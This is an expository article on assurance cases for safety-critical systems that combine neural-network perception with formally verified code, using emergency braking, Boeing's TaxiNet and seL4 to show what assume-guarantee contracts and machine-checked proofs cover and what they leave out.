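# Assurance cases for systems that combine learned and formally verified components

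## What an assurance case is and why proof covers only part of a system

An assurance case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system has a stated property in a stated use. When the property is safety, engineers call the argument a safety case. The *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), from the SCSC, a British association of safety engineers, specifies "a defined application in a defined environment" in its definition. A case for a car on dry motorways therefore does not support conclusions about the same car on ice.

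An assurance case consists of claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is a statement that a reviewer can judge true or false. *Claims, Arguments and Evidence (CAE)*, a guide from the British safety consultancy Adelard, gives "Unit testing is complete" as an example. Evidence is any record that supports a claim, such as a test report or a hardware reliability analysis. The argument explains why the evidence, or a set of smaller claims, is enough to establish the claim above it. In *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*, Rushby (2015) regards this explicit argument as the main novelty. Older guidelines, such as DO-178C for commercial aircraft software, list what a developer must produce without explaining why that is enough.

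A car that brakes by itself when it gets too close to the vehicle ahead could have the following small assurance case.

- Claim: the car keeps a minimum distance from the vehicle ahead.
  - Argument: the car keeps its distance if it measures the gap correctly, commands braking in time and slows down when it brakes.
  - Subclaim: the measured distance lies within a stated error of the true distance. Evidence: suppliers' guarantees for the sensors, and tests in simulation.
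  - Subclaim: whenever the measured distance falls below a danger threshold, the controller commands full braking. Evidence: a mathematical proof about the controller's code.
  - Subclaim: full braking reduces the speed by a stated amount. Evidence: measurements of the brakes.

A reviewer who doubts the top claim can go down the tree and ask at each step whether the lower statements, if true, would be enough to support the one above. Sometimes they prove it outright, and the step is deductive. More often they give strong reasons for it but leave some room for error, which makes the step inductive in Rushby's sense. Safety arguments can hardly avoid inductive steps, because nobody can test every path through software of even moderate size or know everything about the environment it will run in. The tree may also depend on statements that nothing in it supports, such as that the speedometer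 reads correctly. The international standard ISO/IEC 15026 requires an assurance case to include such assumptions explicitly, but it doesn't set how good the contents of the case must be.

Engineers usually draw the tree in one of two notations. The Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which researchers at the University of York devised in the early 1990s, shows claims as "goals", argument steps as "strategies" and references to evidence as "solutions", with further symbols for context, assumptions and justifications. Adelard's notation calls them claims, arguments and evidence, and is named Claims, Arguments, Evidence (CAE). Rushby finds that the two differ mainly in their shapes and the direction of their arrows, though CAE puts more emphasis on a written justification for each step and GSN on the structure of the diagram. Neither notation makes a bad argument good, and SCSC warns users that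 drawing an argument in GSN does not establish its truth.

Safety cases began in British industrial regulation. The nuclear industry wrote them for its designs after the 1957 Windscale accident, and 1965 legislation made them compulsory for that industry. In 1972 a government committee under Lord Robens argued that those who create a risk should be responsible for controlling it, and that regulators should set goals and leave the methods open. Accidents at chemical plants in Flixborough and Seveso pushed European rules in the same direction. After an explosion killed 167 people on the Piper Alpha oil platform in 1988, Lord Cullen's inquiry recommended safety cases for the offshore industry. According to Rushby, reportable offshore accidents in the UK fell by more than 75% within a decade, but a before-and-after comparison cannot show how much of the fall the safety cases caused.

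These early cases were mostly narrative. In the late 1970s, British engineers assessing an American reactor design with a computer-based shutdown system had no good way to fit the computer into the narrative, so they began to require an explicit argument that linked the evidence to the goals. Components that learn from data now cause a similar difficulty.

### Formal verification and learned components

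Formal verification means proving mathematically that a model of a system, or its code, meets a written specification. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2016) describes it as a procedure with three inputs: a model *S* of the system, a model *E* of its environment and a property *Φ*. The verifier determines whether *S* satisfies *Φ* in *E*. If it does not, the verifier typically returns a counterexample, which is a run of the system that breaks the property. A proof that *S* satisfies *Φ* covers every behaviour that the two models allow, which no finite set of tests can do. The method works on substantial software, and Shankar's *Composing High-Assurance Software with the Evidential Tool Bus* lists among its milestones the C compiler CompCert (2008), the operating-system kernel seL4 (2010) and flight software for Airbus aircraft (2010).

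Conventional programmers refine requirements into a specification and the specification into program logic. To build a learned component such as a neural network, which consists of layers of simple numerical units, engineers start from examples instead. An optimisation algorithm adjusts the network's parameters to fit the examples, and the engineers hope the network will also give the right output for inputs outside the training data. Goodloe writes in *Assuring Safety-Critical Machine Learning Enabled Systems* that "the data is the algorithm". At NASA, where Goodloe works, certification depends on tracing every piece of software back to a requirement, and a trained network has nothing comparable to trace.

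### Why proof stops short of the learned part

A proof needs a specification, and nobody has a complete one for recognising pedestrians. Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, point to evidence that rules only partly capture human categories like "pedestrian" and that examples have to supply the rest. That is why engineers train a network for the task. The training set cannot replace the missing specification because it is finite, may not represent what the car will meet, and does not define the correct output for images outside it.

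Even a precise requirement on a perception system can be impossible to state formally. *CAMUS* (2019), which proposes using simulators to specify such systems, starts from the camera's raw input. Any grid of pixel values is technically an image, and for a one-megapixel colour camera the number of possible grids has more than seven million digits. Few of them depict anything, and no formula picks out those that do. To state that the network found every pedestrian, one must also know whether the image contains pedestrians and where, and the pixels do not supply that formally. The requirement "The reported distance is within half a metre of the true one" is precise, and a tester can check it in a simulator, where the true distance is available. But it cannot be stated formally as a property of a function from pixels to numbers, because the true distance is not in the input.

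Salay and Czarnecki estimated how much of ISO 26262, the main functional-safety standard for car software, still applies when a component lacks a specification or an interpretable implementation. They weighted each method by how strongly the standard recommends it. Without a specification, about half of the verification methods and half of the testing methods still apply, even if engineers can interpret the implementation. With a specification but an implementation that nobody can interpret, nearly all of the testing methods still apply, but only about a quarter of the verification methods do. A camera network has neither a specification nor an interpretable implementation, so at most about a quarter of the verification methods and half of the testing methods apply to it.

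Seshia and colleagues suggest leaving the learned component unspecified and instead stating precisely what the whole system must do, such as keep a minimum distance from any object. *VERIFAI* (2019) takes this approach in its toolkit for analysing systems with learned parts, and gives as its reason that a formal specification for perception is "extremely difficult, if not impossible" to write. The top claim of the assurance case is then exact, but the case still needs evidence that the learned component does its part in meeting that claim.

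Size is a further obstacle. Verification tools for networks turn the question into a large system of constraints, or track a simplified set of possible values through the layers. Goodloe reports that these techniques work very well on small examples but are still hard to scale. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, still find severe problems with scale when researchers apply proof directly to large general-purpose models. They also cite successes with the smaller networks that vehicles use for control and perception, including a proof about an emergency braking controller trained by reinforcement learning. Even a small change to a network during retraining can invalidate the earlier analysis. Better tools and faster computers may reduce this obstacle, unlike the others. They will not supply the missing specification,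 which a verifier needs in order to have a property to check.

Finally, a theorem is about mathematical objects, not physical ones such as a car on a road. *The Past, Present and Future of Cyber-Physical Systems* concludes that any definitive statement about a system's safety is really a statement about a model of the system, an idea it credits to the computer scientist Hermann Kopetz. In 1988 the philosopher James Fetzer went further and argued that program verification was impossible in principle, because programs run on physical machines, which proofs cannot cover. Paulson (2025), in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, answers that the argument applies only to people who think verification makes testing unnecessary. The engineers of seL4 clearly do not think this, since they still test its timing, its fit with other software and the code whose correctness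 their proof assumes.

Fetzer's point applies to both a few lines of braking code and a camera network, but it is a bigger problem for the network. Chip makers build silicon to follow the logic of a program, and it does so billions of times a second for years. A model of a street, by contrast, has to match the street as it is, and Seshia and colleagues think it may be impossible even to define all the variables that matter in rush-hour traffic. Proving that a camera network sees correctly would require such a model, but proving that a controller brakes when its input falls below a threshold does not.

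So in practice, developers test their perception networks. In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) published a complete safety case for the learned part of SMIRK, a system that brakes for pedestrians in a simulator. They used only testing because it is much more mature than formal verification for networks like theirs. A system's operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions, such as roads, weather and speeds, in which it is meant to work. Borg and colleagues kept SMIRK's ODD as small as they could, but the case still needed 34 items of evidence.

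### An emergency braking system, part by part

SMIRK's safety case concerns the learned component. *ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) presents an assurance case for a complete but simplified braking system, using both proof and testing. In its hypothetical example, a regulator requires a manufacturer to show, with confidence *z*, that the car stays at least *x* metres from the car in front in at least *y*% of cases.

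Three sensors estimate the gap to the car in front. The radar's maker guarantees a limit on its error as long as the car in front is wide enough. The laser sensor's maker does the same as long as there is no rain or snow. The camera network should work well in practice but has no guarantee. A median filter takes the middle reading. A throttle controller uses that value to hold a set gap, and a brake filter overrides the throttle and applies the brakes when the gap becomes dangerous.

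| Part | Claim | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Radar | Error stays within a bound if the car ahead is wide enough | Supplier's guarantee |
| Laser sensor | Error stays within a bound without rain or snow | Supplier's guarantee |
| Camera network | None of its own | Simulation tests of the fused distance |
| Median filter | Output is accurate when radar and laser are | Proof |
| Brake filter | Full braking below the danger threshold | Proof |
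| Brakes | Full braking slows the car by a stated amount | Assumption, which separate brake tests could justify |

The proved parts are small pieces of ordinary arithmetic. The brake filter must command full braking whenever *d* ≤ *b* + *e*, where *d* is the fused distance, *b* is the buffer the car needs and *e* is the largest permitted error. Adding *e* allows for a reading that is too long. If the true gap has shrunk to *b*, the reading can be at most *b* + *e*, so the filter still brakes. Vin and colleagues used Lean 4, a program that checks mathematical proofs line by line, to prove that the code meets this requirement. The throttle controller needs no proof of its own for this purpose, because the filter overrides it whenever *d* ≤ *b* + *e*.

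A proof about the median filter's simple code makes up for ignorance about the learned camera network. The median of three numbers always lies within the range spanned by any two of them. If the radar and laser readings are both within *e* of the true distance, the median is too, whatever the camera network outputs. In good conditions, the argument therefore does not depend on the network.

In bad conditions, the system can depend on the camera again. Vin and colleagues model a failing radar as overestimating distance and a failing laser as underestimating it. Behind a narrow vehicle in the rain, both can fail at once, which makes the camera's reading the middle one. Neither a supplier's guarantee nor a proof covers that situation, so they used their tests to examine conditions outside the two guarantees. The case study is a simulation with no trained network, and its "camera" reading is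 the true distance plus a small random error. It therefore demonstrates a way of arguing but provides no evidence about how a real camera network would perform.

Vin and colleagues assume that full braking achieves the stated slowdown with a probability of at least 99%, at a confidence level of 99.9%. (The confidence level is how often a statistical procedure would give a correct bound if someone repeated it many times.) They also assume that the speedometer is accurate. Another proof shows that the claims about perception, control and brakes jointly imply that the car keeps its distance. The step from these claims to the conclusion is therefore deductive, even though several of its premises are uncertain.

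This kind of assurance case is a hybrid argument, in which some claims rest on proof and others on tests, field data or assumption. These kinds of support can't be measured on a single scale. The theorem about the brake filter holds for every input that the model admits. The test result holds with some probability, for situations like those the testers sampled, and the radar guarantee is only as reliable as the company that gives it. A frontier AI model, meaning a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability available, makes this problem harder because training produces nearly all of its behaviour. For both the car and the AI model, the question is what we can conclude about the whole system from such mixed evidence, and how firmly.

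## Dividing a system with assume-guarantee contracts

A proof about a brake filter and a test report on a camera network support a common conclusion only if the proof relies on no more than the tests can establish. Engineers check this with assume-guarantee contracts, each of which states what one component may assume about its inputs and surroundings and what it then guarantees. Designers of modular software used contracts first, and engineers later extended them to systems in which software controls physical machinery, as *A Compositional Approach to Diagnosing Faults in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) recounts.

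### Satisfaction, refinement and composition

Incer, Badithela and colleagues (2023), in *Pacti*, define contracts in terms of behaviours. A behaviour is one possible history of all the system's variables, such as the speed, the measured gap and the brake command over a whole drive. A component *M* is the set of behaviours it allows. A contract (*A*, *G*) consists of two more sets: *A* contains the behaviours in which the assumptions hold, and *G* those in which the guarantees hold. The component satisfies the contract if

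*M* ∩ *A* ⊆ *G*, or equivalently *M* ⊆ *G* ∪ ¬*A*.

The symbols ∩, ∪ and ¬ stand for "and", "or" and "not", and ⊆ means that everything on the left also belongs to the right. So *G* holds in every behaviour of the component in which *A* holds. The contract does not restrict behaviours in which the assumption fails. For example, if a brake controller's contract assumes a distance error of at most 2 m, a controller that stops working when the error reaches 3 m still satisfies the contract.

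Refinement is the relation by which a stronger contract can stand in for a weaker one. The contract (*A*, *G*) refines (*A′*, *G′*) if

*A′* ⊆ *A* and *G* ∪ ¬*A* ⊆ *G′* ∪ ¬*A′*.

One contract refines another if it assumes no more and guarantees at least as much wherever the other applies. For example, "error at most 2 m, in dry or rainy weather" refines "error at most 5 m, in dry weather". A team can replace a camera network without repeating the proofs about the brakes if the new network satisfies a contract that refines the old contract.

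Composition gives the contract of two connected parts. For contracts (*A*, *G*) and (*A′*, *G′*) it is:

- Guarantees: (*G* ∪ ¬*A*) ∩ (*G′* ∪ ¬*A′*)
- Assumptions: (*A* ∩ *A′*) ∪ (*A* ∩ ¬*G*) ∪ (*A′* ∩ ¬*G′*)

The combined guarantee is that both parts satisfy their own contracts. Suppose that perception assumes suitable weather, *W*, and guarantees a small error, *E*, while the controller assumes *E* and guarantees timely braking, *B*. The combined assumption is then (*W* ∩ *E*) ∪ (*W* ∩ ¬*E*) ∪ (*E* ∩ ¬*B*). The union of the first two terms is *W*. The last term contains only behaviours in which the controller violates its contract, and a correct controller has none. So the pair needs only suitable weather from outside to brake in time. The error bound no longer has to be assumed because perception guarantees it.

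The quotient operation takes a contract for the whole system and contracts for the existing parts, and gives the least demanding contract for the missing part. Merging combines several requirements on the same part, such as accuracy and timing.

Incer and colleagues' tool, also called Pacti, computes all of these. The formulas grow longer with every operation, so Pacti simplifies each result until it contains only the variables at the system's outer interface. It replaces the exact result with a slightly looser or stricter contract that is still valid. The tool handles only linear inequalities so far, according to *Early Design Exploration of Aerospace Systems Using Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (2024). Braking distance grows with the square of the speed, so an engineer using Pacti for an emergency braking system would have to fix the speed or approximate the curve with straight lines.

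### The braking example in numbers

Suppose that a car drives towards a stationary obstacle at up to 20 m/s (72 km/h). Its parts have these contracts:

| Part | Assumes | Guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Obstacle in view, conditions inside the ODD | Measured gap within 2 m of the true gap |
| Controller | Nothing about accuracy | Full-braking command at every reading of 29 m or less |
| Sampling and brake activation | Electronics in working order | Total delay of at most 0.1 s |
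| Brakes | Dry road, sound tyres | Deceleration of at least 8 m/s² |

The threshold of 29 m is the sum of three distances:

- Braking takes at most *v*²/2*a* = 20²/(2 × 8) = 25 m.
- During the delay, the car covers at most 20 × 0.1 = 2 m.
- The reading may be 2 m too long.

This is enough to stop the car in time. At the last reading above 29 m before the car brakes, the true gap is more than 27 m. The brakes act at most 0.1 s later, when more than 25 m remains, and the car stops within 25 m. If a later reading rises above 29 m and releases the brakes, the true gap is still more than 27 m, so the same calculation applies again. In the brake filter's rule *d* ≤ *b* + *e*, the buffer *b* is 27 m and the permitted error *e* is 2 m.

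If perception can guarantee only an error of at most 5 m, the threshold has to rise to 32 m. If someone installs the less accurate network but leaves the threshold at 29 m, the true gap at the last reading before braking could be as small as 24 m, and it would shrink to 22 m during the delay. The car needs 25 m to stop, so it would hit the obstacle at √(20² − 2 × 8 × 22), or about 7 m/s (25 km/h), even though the controller and the brakes both satisfied their contracts. A refinement check would have caught the mistake on paper, because "at most 5 m" does not refine "at most 2 m".

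A higher threshold can make the car brake earlier than it needs to, because readings can also be too short. With an error of up to 2 m, the car may brake fully at a true gap of 31 m, although 27 m would be enough. With an error of up to 5 m, it may do so at 37 m. Each extra metre of error adds one metre to the threshold and two metres to the range of gaps at which the car may brake unnecessarily early.

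### When each part relies on the other

In the composition above, the controller relied on perception but not the other way round. In a moving vehicle, the camera's view also depends on where the controller has steered. *Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems* (Astorga, Hsieh and colleagues, 2023) studies a farm robot that drives between two rows of maize. If the robot turns more than 30° away from the rows' direction, its camera faces the plants and the perception network fails. The network therefore gives good readings if the controller keeps the robot straight, which the controller does if the readings are good.

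These two statements don't imply that the robot stays straight, because "*X* if *Y*" and "*Y* if *X*" are both true when *X* and *Y* are both false. A robot that stands sideways, gets useless readings and wanders into the maize violates neither contract, because neither contract's assumption holds.

Induction over time repairs the argument. Suppose that:

- the robot starts out straight;
- whenever it is straight at step *t*, the reading at step *t* is good;
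- whenever it is straight and the reading is good at step *t*, it is still straight at step *t* + 1.

The starting conditions ensure a good first reading, which ensures a straight heading at the next step, and so on for as long as the robot runs. The repair requires a starting point that needs no assumption, and each guarantee must hold for one step longer than the assumption it relies on. If both parts reacted to each other in the same instant, neither guarantee could be established first.

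This kind of induction proves that something bad never happens, but it cannot prove that something good eventually happens. For example, if two drivers at a narrow bridge each promise to cross only after the other has crossed, both can wait forever without breaking their promises.

Pacti avoids the problem by rejecting any composition of two parts in which each part's output feeds the other and both parts' assumptions depend on those outputs. An engineer can work around this restriction by treating the gap at each time step as a separate variable, so that every dependency runs forwards in time. That works for a fixed number of steps, but a claim about a drive of any length still needs the induction.

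The braking calculation also assumes a true gap of more than 27 m when the obstacle first comes into view. If a crate falls off a lorry 15 m ahead, every part can satisfy its contract and the car will still hit the crate.

### Deriving what perception must deliver

The 2 m error bound is stricter than the braking system needs. The car stops in time as long as every true gap of 27 m or less produces a reading of 29 m or less. If the network reports 28 m when the obstacle is 10 m away, the 18 m error is harmless because the car brakes fully at either reading. If engineers can work out the weakest assumption under which the rest of the system is safe, they avoid rejecting networks for harmless errors.

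*Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) presents a method for computing such assumptions automatically. The paper applies it to an experimental Boeing system that keeps aircraft on the centre line of a taxiway. The system's 24-layer perception network, TaxiNet, uses a camera image to estimate the plane's distance from the line and its angle to it. The controller then steers left, right or straight on. The plane must stay within 8 m of the line and within 35° of its direction.

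They divide the system into *M*₁, the controller and a model of the plane's motion, and *M*₂, the camera and the network. A simple rule connects the two:

- if *M*₁ has the safety property *P* in every system that satisfies the assumption *A*,
- and *M*₂ satisfies *A*,
- then *M*₁ and *M*₂ together have the property *P*.

To find *A*, they use a model checker, a program that explores every state a model can reach. The method has four steps:

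1. Check *M*₁ with perfect perception, to find faults that have nothing to do with the network. TaxiNet's controller had none.
2. Let the network's estimates take any value, however wrong, and find every sequence of events that ends in an error.
3. Work backwards from each error, and also mark as errors the states from which no later estimate could prevent it.
4. Delete the errors and every step that leads into them. The remaining state machine contains the sequences of estimates that keep the plane safe.

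The result is the weakest assumption for the chosen interface. If the interface includes both true and estimated positions, a perception system satisfies the assumption exactly when the whole system is safe.

The assumptions were small. With three bands for the plane's position and three for its heading, *M*₁ has 99 states and the assumption has 7. With 101 position bands, *M*₁ has 92,709 states and the assumption has 301. That calculation took 81.5 seconds on a laptop.

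Păsăreanu and colleagues also extract rules for single images. One rule covers a plane at least 2.7 m to the right of the line and pointing more than 11.66° to the right. Three of the nine possible estimates are acceptable: right of the line and pointing right, right of the line and pointing straight, and near the line and pointing right. Only the first is correct, but all three make the controller steer left. Their industrial partner uses such rules to help write requirements for networks.

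The rule's second condition, that *M*₂ satisfies *A*, has not yet been proved. Păsăreanu and colleagues consider a proof infeasible for the usual reasons of size and modelling. They suggest testing the network against the requirements and monitoring its output during operation. A monitor has no access to the plane's true position, so they compute a stricter assumption that refers only to the estimates. Its 7 states match the 7 combinations of position and heading that the modelled plane can reach safely. In effect, the monitor works out where the plane must be from its starting point and the commands since then. It therefore depends entirely on the model of the plane's motion, which does not include gusts of wind or slippery patches.

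Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, tested the network on 11,108 images for which they knew the plane's true position. The network chose the correct position band, out of five, for 62.39% of the images and the correct heading band, out of three, for 69.99%. When the plane was pointing straight ahead, the network identified the heading correctly in 4,748 of 7,035 cases.

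They turned these counts into a table of probabilities, replaced the camera and the network with the table, and calculated how likely the plane was to leave the taxiway within a given number of steps. They also tried a check on the network's internal values that filters out images the network is likely to misclassify. On the 82.1% of images that passed, accuracy rose to 65.78% for position and 76% for heading, and the calculated risk to the plane fell.

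The calculation assumes that the images are representative and that the mix of conditions does not change. In *Compositional Verification and Runtime Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, a talk on both studies, Pasareanu responds that a system should be safe at least in this average case. That is a fair minimum, but the model also draws each estimate independently of the one before. On a real taxiway, a skid mark or low sun can mislead the network for many images in a row, and it is these runs of errors that carry a plane off the taxiway.

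The same kind of table also shows how often the network would break the monitor's assumption. The probability of at least one violation approaches 1 as the run gets longer. It rises more slowly for a more accurate version of the network, but neither version satisfies the contract. The monitor can still keep the modelled plane safe by stopping it, but this interrupts its journey.

### Contracts built from a network's errors

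Astorga and colleagues start from the errors that a network makes. They prove that the system would be safe with perfect perception, using an invariant, which is a set of safe states that the system never leaves once inside. Their perception contract is a formula about pairs of true and estimated values. A pair satisfies the contract only if the controller, acting on the estimate, keeps the system inside the invariant from every state in the invariant that has those true values. If all the network's estimates satisfy the contract, and the model of the environment covers everything the real environment can do, then the system stays safe, by induction over time steps.

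Such a contract can permit different errors in different places. A car in the middle of its lane and pointing along the road can tolerate a large error, but a car at the edge cannot. Astorga and colleagues doubt that people could write these formulas by hand, so they use two programs to search for them. One program builds a decision tree that admits all the harmless pairs from a set of sample images. The other searches for a harmful pair that the tree admits. If it finds one, the first program adds the pair to its examples and builds a new tree.

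They tested the method on a simulated electric car that uses a lane-detection network to follow a 4 m wide lane at 2.5 to 3 m/s. They used 24,144 images to divide the car's positions and headings into 40 regions. In 30 of these, all the network's errors were harmless. With the more detailed of two sets of features, the search found a contract for each of the 30 regions. It also found contracts for the other 10, which allow the harmless estimates and exclude the harmful ones. On 800 new simulated drives, contracts with these features correctly classified 99.89% of the estimates in the 30 safe regions and 88.57% in the other 10.

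Astorga and colleagues first chose an invariant that required the car to get closer to the ideal position and heading at every step. Hardly any real network could meet this requirement, because near the centre line even a tiny error can place the car on the wrong side and make it steer away. They then relaxed the requirement for when the car is already close to the centre and well aligned, which does not endanger the car.

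The solver used to prove that a contract preserves the invariant approximates some functions and sometimes returns harmful pairs that the contract excludes. Astorga and colleagues accepted the contract when the solver returned only such false alarms, and they acknowledge that this is not strictly a proof.

The set of all harmless pairs plays the same role here as the weakest assumption for TaxiNet, but it may be too complicated for a simple formula. A perception contract covers a manageable part of the set that includes what the network did on the sample images.

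*Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (Miao, Darir and Mitra, 2026) separates two conditions that a perception contract must meet, correctness and conformance. Engineers can prove correctness, which means that the controller keeps the system safe for every estimate the contract allows. They can only test conformance, which means that the network's estimates stay within the contract.

During operation, a car has the estimate but not the true value, so it has to use the contract in reverse to work out which true values are possible. *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications* (2023) proposes contracts that map each perceived value to its possible error. The braking rule is a simple case. A reading of 29 m can mean any true gap from 27 to 31 m, so the car acts as if the gap were 27 m.

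Miao and colleagues built a more general version into a simulated cruise control that keeps its lane and its distance. Their system estimates the set of states that could have produced a reading, picks the most dangerous one and passes it to the controller. They prove that this keeps the car safe if the contract conforms. They then ran 54 scenarios that combined three roads, six kinds of weather and three controllers:

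| Perception | Safe scenarios out of 54 |
|---|---|
| Perfect | 54 |
| Real networks | 9, all in clear weather |
| Real networks with correction | 42 |

The correction made 33 of the 45 unsafe scenarios safe and lengthened the drives by only 2.8% on average. In the other 12, the true state lay outside the system's estimated set, so the theorem's condition did not hold and these failures do not contradict the theorem. On held-out data, the estimated set contained the true state 91.2% of the time. If misses were independent, the set would contain the true state for 20 readings in a row only about 16% of the time. A single miss need not cause a crash, but a 91.2% rate cannot support a claim that the car is always safe.

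### Hazards that the contracts miss

Some hazards cannot be traced to a single component. In one of Astorga and colleagues' simulations, the car drives in the right-hand lane of a three-lane road, close to the middle lane and pointing towards it. The network detects only two lanes, so the system places the car in the left one and does not steer it back to the right. The car stays within the invariant at low speed but not at higher speed. An engineer who examined the perception error only at low speed would find it harmless, and the higher speed is harmless when perception works. The perception contract rules out this estimate because it must hold for every speed in the model, but it offers no such protection against factors that the model leaves out.

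Hazards can also arise between the parts. Suppose that the braking system's designers allow 0.05 s for sampling and 0.05 s for the brakes, but leave out the 0.03 s that the cable network between them adds. The sampling and the brakes both meet their contracts, yet at 20 m/s the car travels an extra 0.6 m before it brakes. Contract algebra cannot reveal a part that has no contract or a missing top-level claim. For example, a car that brakes hard for every obstacle may satisfy "stops before the obstacle" and still cause the driver behind to run into it.

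A value's meaning may not be clear from the interface. TaxiNet's designers scaled its outputs to the safe range, so it can never report that the plane is more than 8 m from the line. A test that only checked whether the outputs were in range would always pass, even when the plane was farther away. In the braking example, the measured gap is a single number, so a reading of 40 m could be the distance to an obstacle in the car's path, the distance to a vehicle in the next lane, or a default value for "nothing detected". If the perception and controller teams interpret it differently, the contracts will appear to match when they don't. The contract has to specify which object the distance refers to and how the network reports that it has detected none.

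Some contracts rest on assumptions that nobody checks. In *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) found that TaxiNet estimated the plane's heading correctly for 91.25% of bright images but only 53.87% of dark ones. A contract based on daylight tests therefore provides no evidence about taxiing at dusk. Watson and colleagues add that a contract cannot show how safe a system is once a component fails to meet it, which is why they and others attach probabilities to the behaviour of the parts. The braking contract in the example also rests on an unchecked assumption. If the road is so slippery that the brakes achieve only 4 m/s², the braking distance doubles to 50 m, and a threshold of 29 m is far too short.

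Testing a contract is harder than testing an ordinary property, because a component automatically satisfies its contract whenever the assumption fails. If a contract assumes a speed of at most 20 m/s, a thousand simulated drives at 25 m/s would not violate it, but they would not provide evidence for it either. Testers therefore have to record whether the assumption held in each run and count only the runs in which it did. *Some Algebraic Aspects of Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (2023) lists as an open question whether methods for testing properties can be soundly applied to contracts.

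Contracts can help engineers find out which assumptions they are making. *Refining Perception Contracts* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) analyses an aircraft that lands by camera and a drone that flies through a series of gates. Its method identifies the conditions under which each is safe, and can find conditions that might make it unsafe, such as a low sun. *Lyapunov Perception Contracts for Operating Design Domains* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2025) uses a related kind of contract to work out the operating design domain of an automated landing system, including the lighting in which it remains stable. The operator can then check conditions against this range before relying on the system.

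## What a machine-checked proof of software covers

The braking example relies on proofs about two small pieces of code, the median filter and the brake filter. Several other things have to be right before these proofs apply to the computer in a car. The median filter is simple enough to trace from the requirement to the chip.

### From the requirement to the chip

The requirement is that the car should measure the gap correctly even if one of its three sensors is wrong. To write a specification, engineers have to decide what "correctly" means. Let *a*, *b* and *c* be the readings, *t* the true distance and *e* the permitted error. The specification is then:

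For all real numbers *a*, *b*, *c*, *t* and *e*, if at least two of the readings *a*, *b* and *c* lie within *e* of *t*, so does the filter's output.

Next they need a model of the program. Suppose that the filter computes

*m* = max(min(*a*, *b*), min(max(*a*, *b*), *c*)).

The formula always makes *m* the middle reading. If *c* lies between *a* and *b*, it gives *c*. If *c* is smaller than both, it gives the smaller of *a* and *b*, and if *c* is larger than both, the larger.

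The proof is short. At most one of the three readings is greater than *m*, so at least one of the two accurate readings is no greater than *m*. That reading is at least *t* − *e*, so *m* is too. Likewise, at most one reading is smaller than *m*, so at least one accurate reading is no smaller, and *m* is at most *t* + *e*. Both bounds hold whatever the third reading is.

For a machine-checked proof, the engineers write these steps in the language of a proof assistant such as Lean, which Vin and colleagues used. A small core of the proof assistant accepts the proof only if every step follows from the definitions and the rules of logic. A compiler then translates the filter's source code into instructions that the chip runs.

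Despite this proof, the car can still fail in several ways:

- Two sensors can fail together. At a true gap of 27 m, readings of 45, 45 and 27 m have a median of 45 m, and the car does not brake. This does not contradict the theorem, which assumes two accurate readings.
- The numbers in the theorem have no units. If the sensors report feet and the brake filter expects metres, the car brakes only when the gap has shrunk to 29 feet, or about 9 m.
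- The readings may come from different moments, although *t* is a single number. At 20 m/s, a reading that is 0.1 s old is already 2 m out.
- Computers use floating-point numbers instead of real ones. These include a special value called "not a number", which results from operations such as 0/0 and makes every comparison false. If the camera network outputs this value as *c*, and the code for min and max returns the second argument whenever its comparison is false, the filter outputs it too. The test "is the distance at most 29 m?" is then also false, so the car does not brake, even though the radar and the laser were both right.
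- A faulty compiler can produce the wrong instructions, and a faulty chip can execute the right ones wrongly.

A more detailed model can deal with some of these. For example, an attempt to prove the theorem for floating-point numbers would fail and reveal the problem with the special value. But no model of the filter alone can rule out two sensors failing together.

### The trusted base

The trusted base is everything that must be correct for a proof to hold for the running system. For the median filter, it includes the specification, the model of the programming language, the proof checker, the compiler and the chip. It doesn't include the proof itself, because the checker would reject a wrong step. In an assurance case, each item in the trusted base needs its own support, usually from tests or expert review, so even the "proved" branch of the braking argument is partly a hybrid argument.

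seL4 is an established example. It is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that controls which programs can use which memory and devices. A car maker could use such a kernel to keep the braking software separate from the entertainment system. According to the seL4 project, the binary code of the ARM and 64-bit RISC-V versions implements the behaviour in an abstract specification "and nothing more". The developers also proved integrity, which means that programs cannot change data without permission, and confidentiality, which means that they cannot read it without permission. The proofs rule out whole classes of programming errors, such as writing past the end of a block of memory, although the seL4 project notes that not every platform and configuration has all the proofs.

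The developers list their assumptions in seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*:

- About 340 lines of handwritten assembly code, in the ARM version, are correct.
- About 1,200 lines of boot code bring the kernel into a correct initial state.
- The hardware works as the model predicts, and the kernel manages its caches correctly.
- No other device with direct access to memory overwrites the kernel.
- The logic is consistent, and the proof checker checked this proof correctly.

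The developers had to identify by hand the conditions that keep the kernel's own memory access normal, and the checker cannot detect any they missed. The confidentiality proof covers only the channels in the hardware model, which leaves out timing, so a program might still infer a secret from how long an operation takes.

On supported architectures, the compiler does not have to be assumed correct, because an automatic tool proves that the compiled binary matches the C code. The developers consider the proof checker very unlikely to be wrong and advise sceptics to worry about the other assumptions first. A second checker can reduce the remaining risk, because disagreements between independent checkers expose bugs that neither would catch alone (Lean presentation, 2026).

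In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, kirancodes describes an attack on lean-zip, a compression program that ten AI agents wrote and verified in Lean. One of its main theorems is that compressing and then decompressing any data under a gigabyte returns the original. kirancodes removed the theorems and documentation and had a Claude agent look for bugs, mainly by fuzzing, which means running a program on many generated inputs and watching for crashes. About 106 million runs produced no memory errors in the verified code. But the agent found a memory error in the Lean runtime, which every compiled Lean program depends on. It also found that a 156-byte file could crash the archive reader if its contents were listed as several exabytes in size. The proofs didn't cover the archive reader, and they assumed that the runtime was correct.

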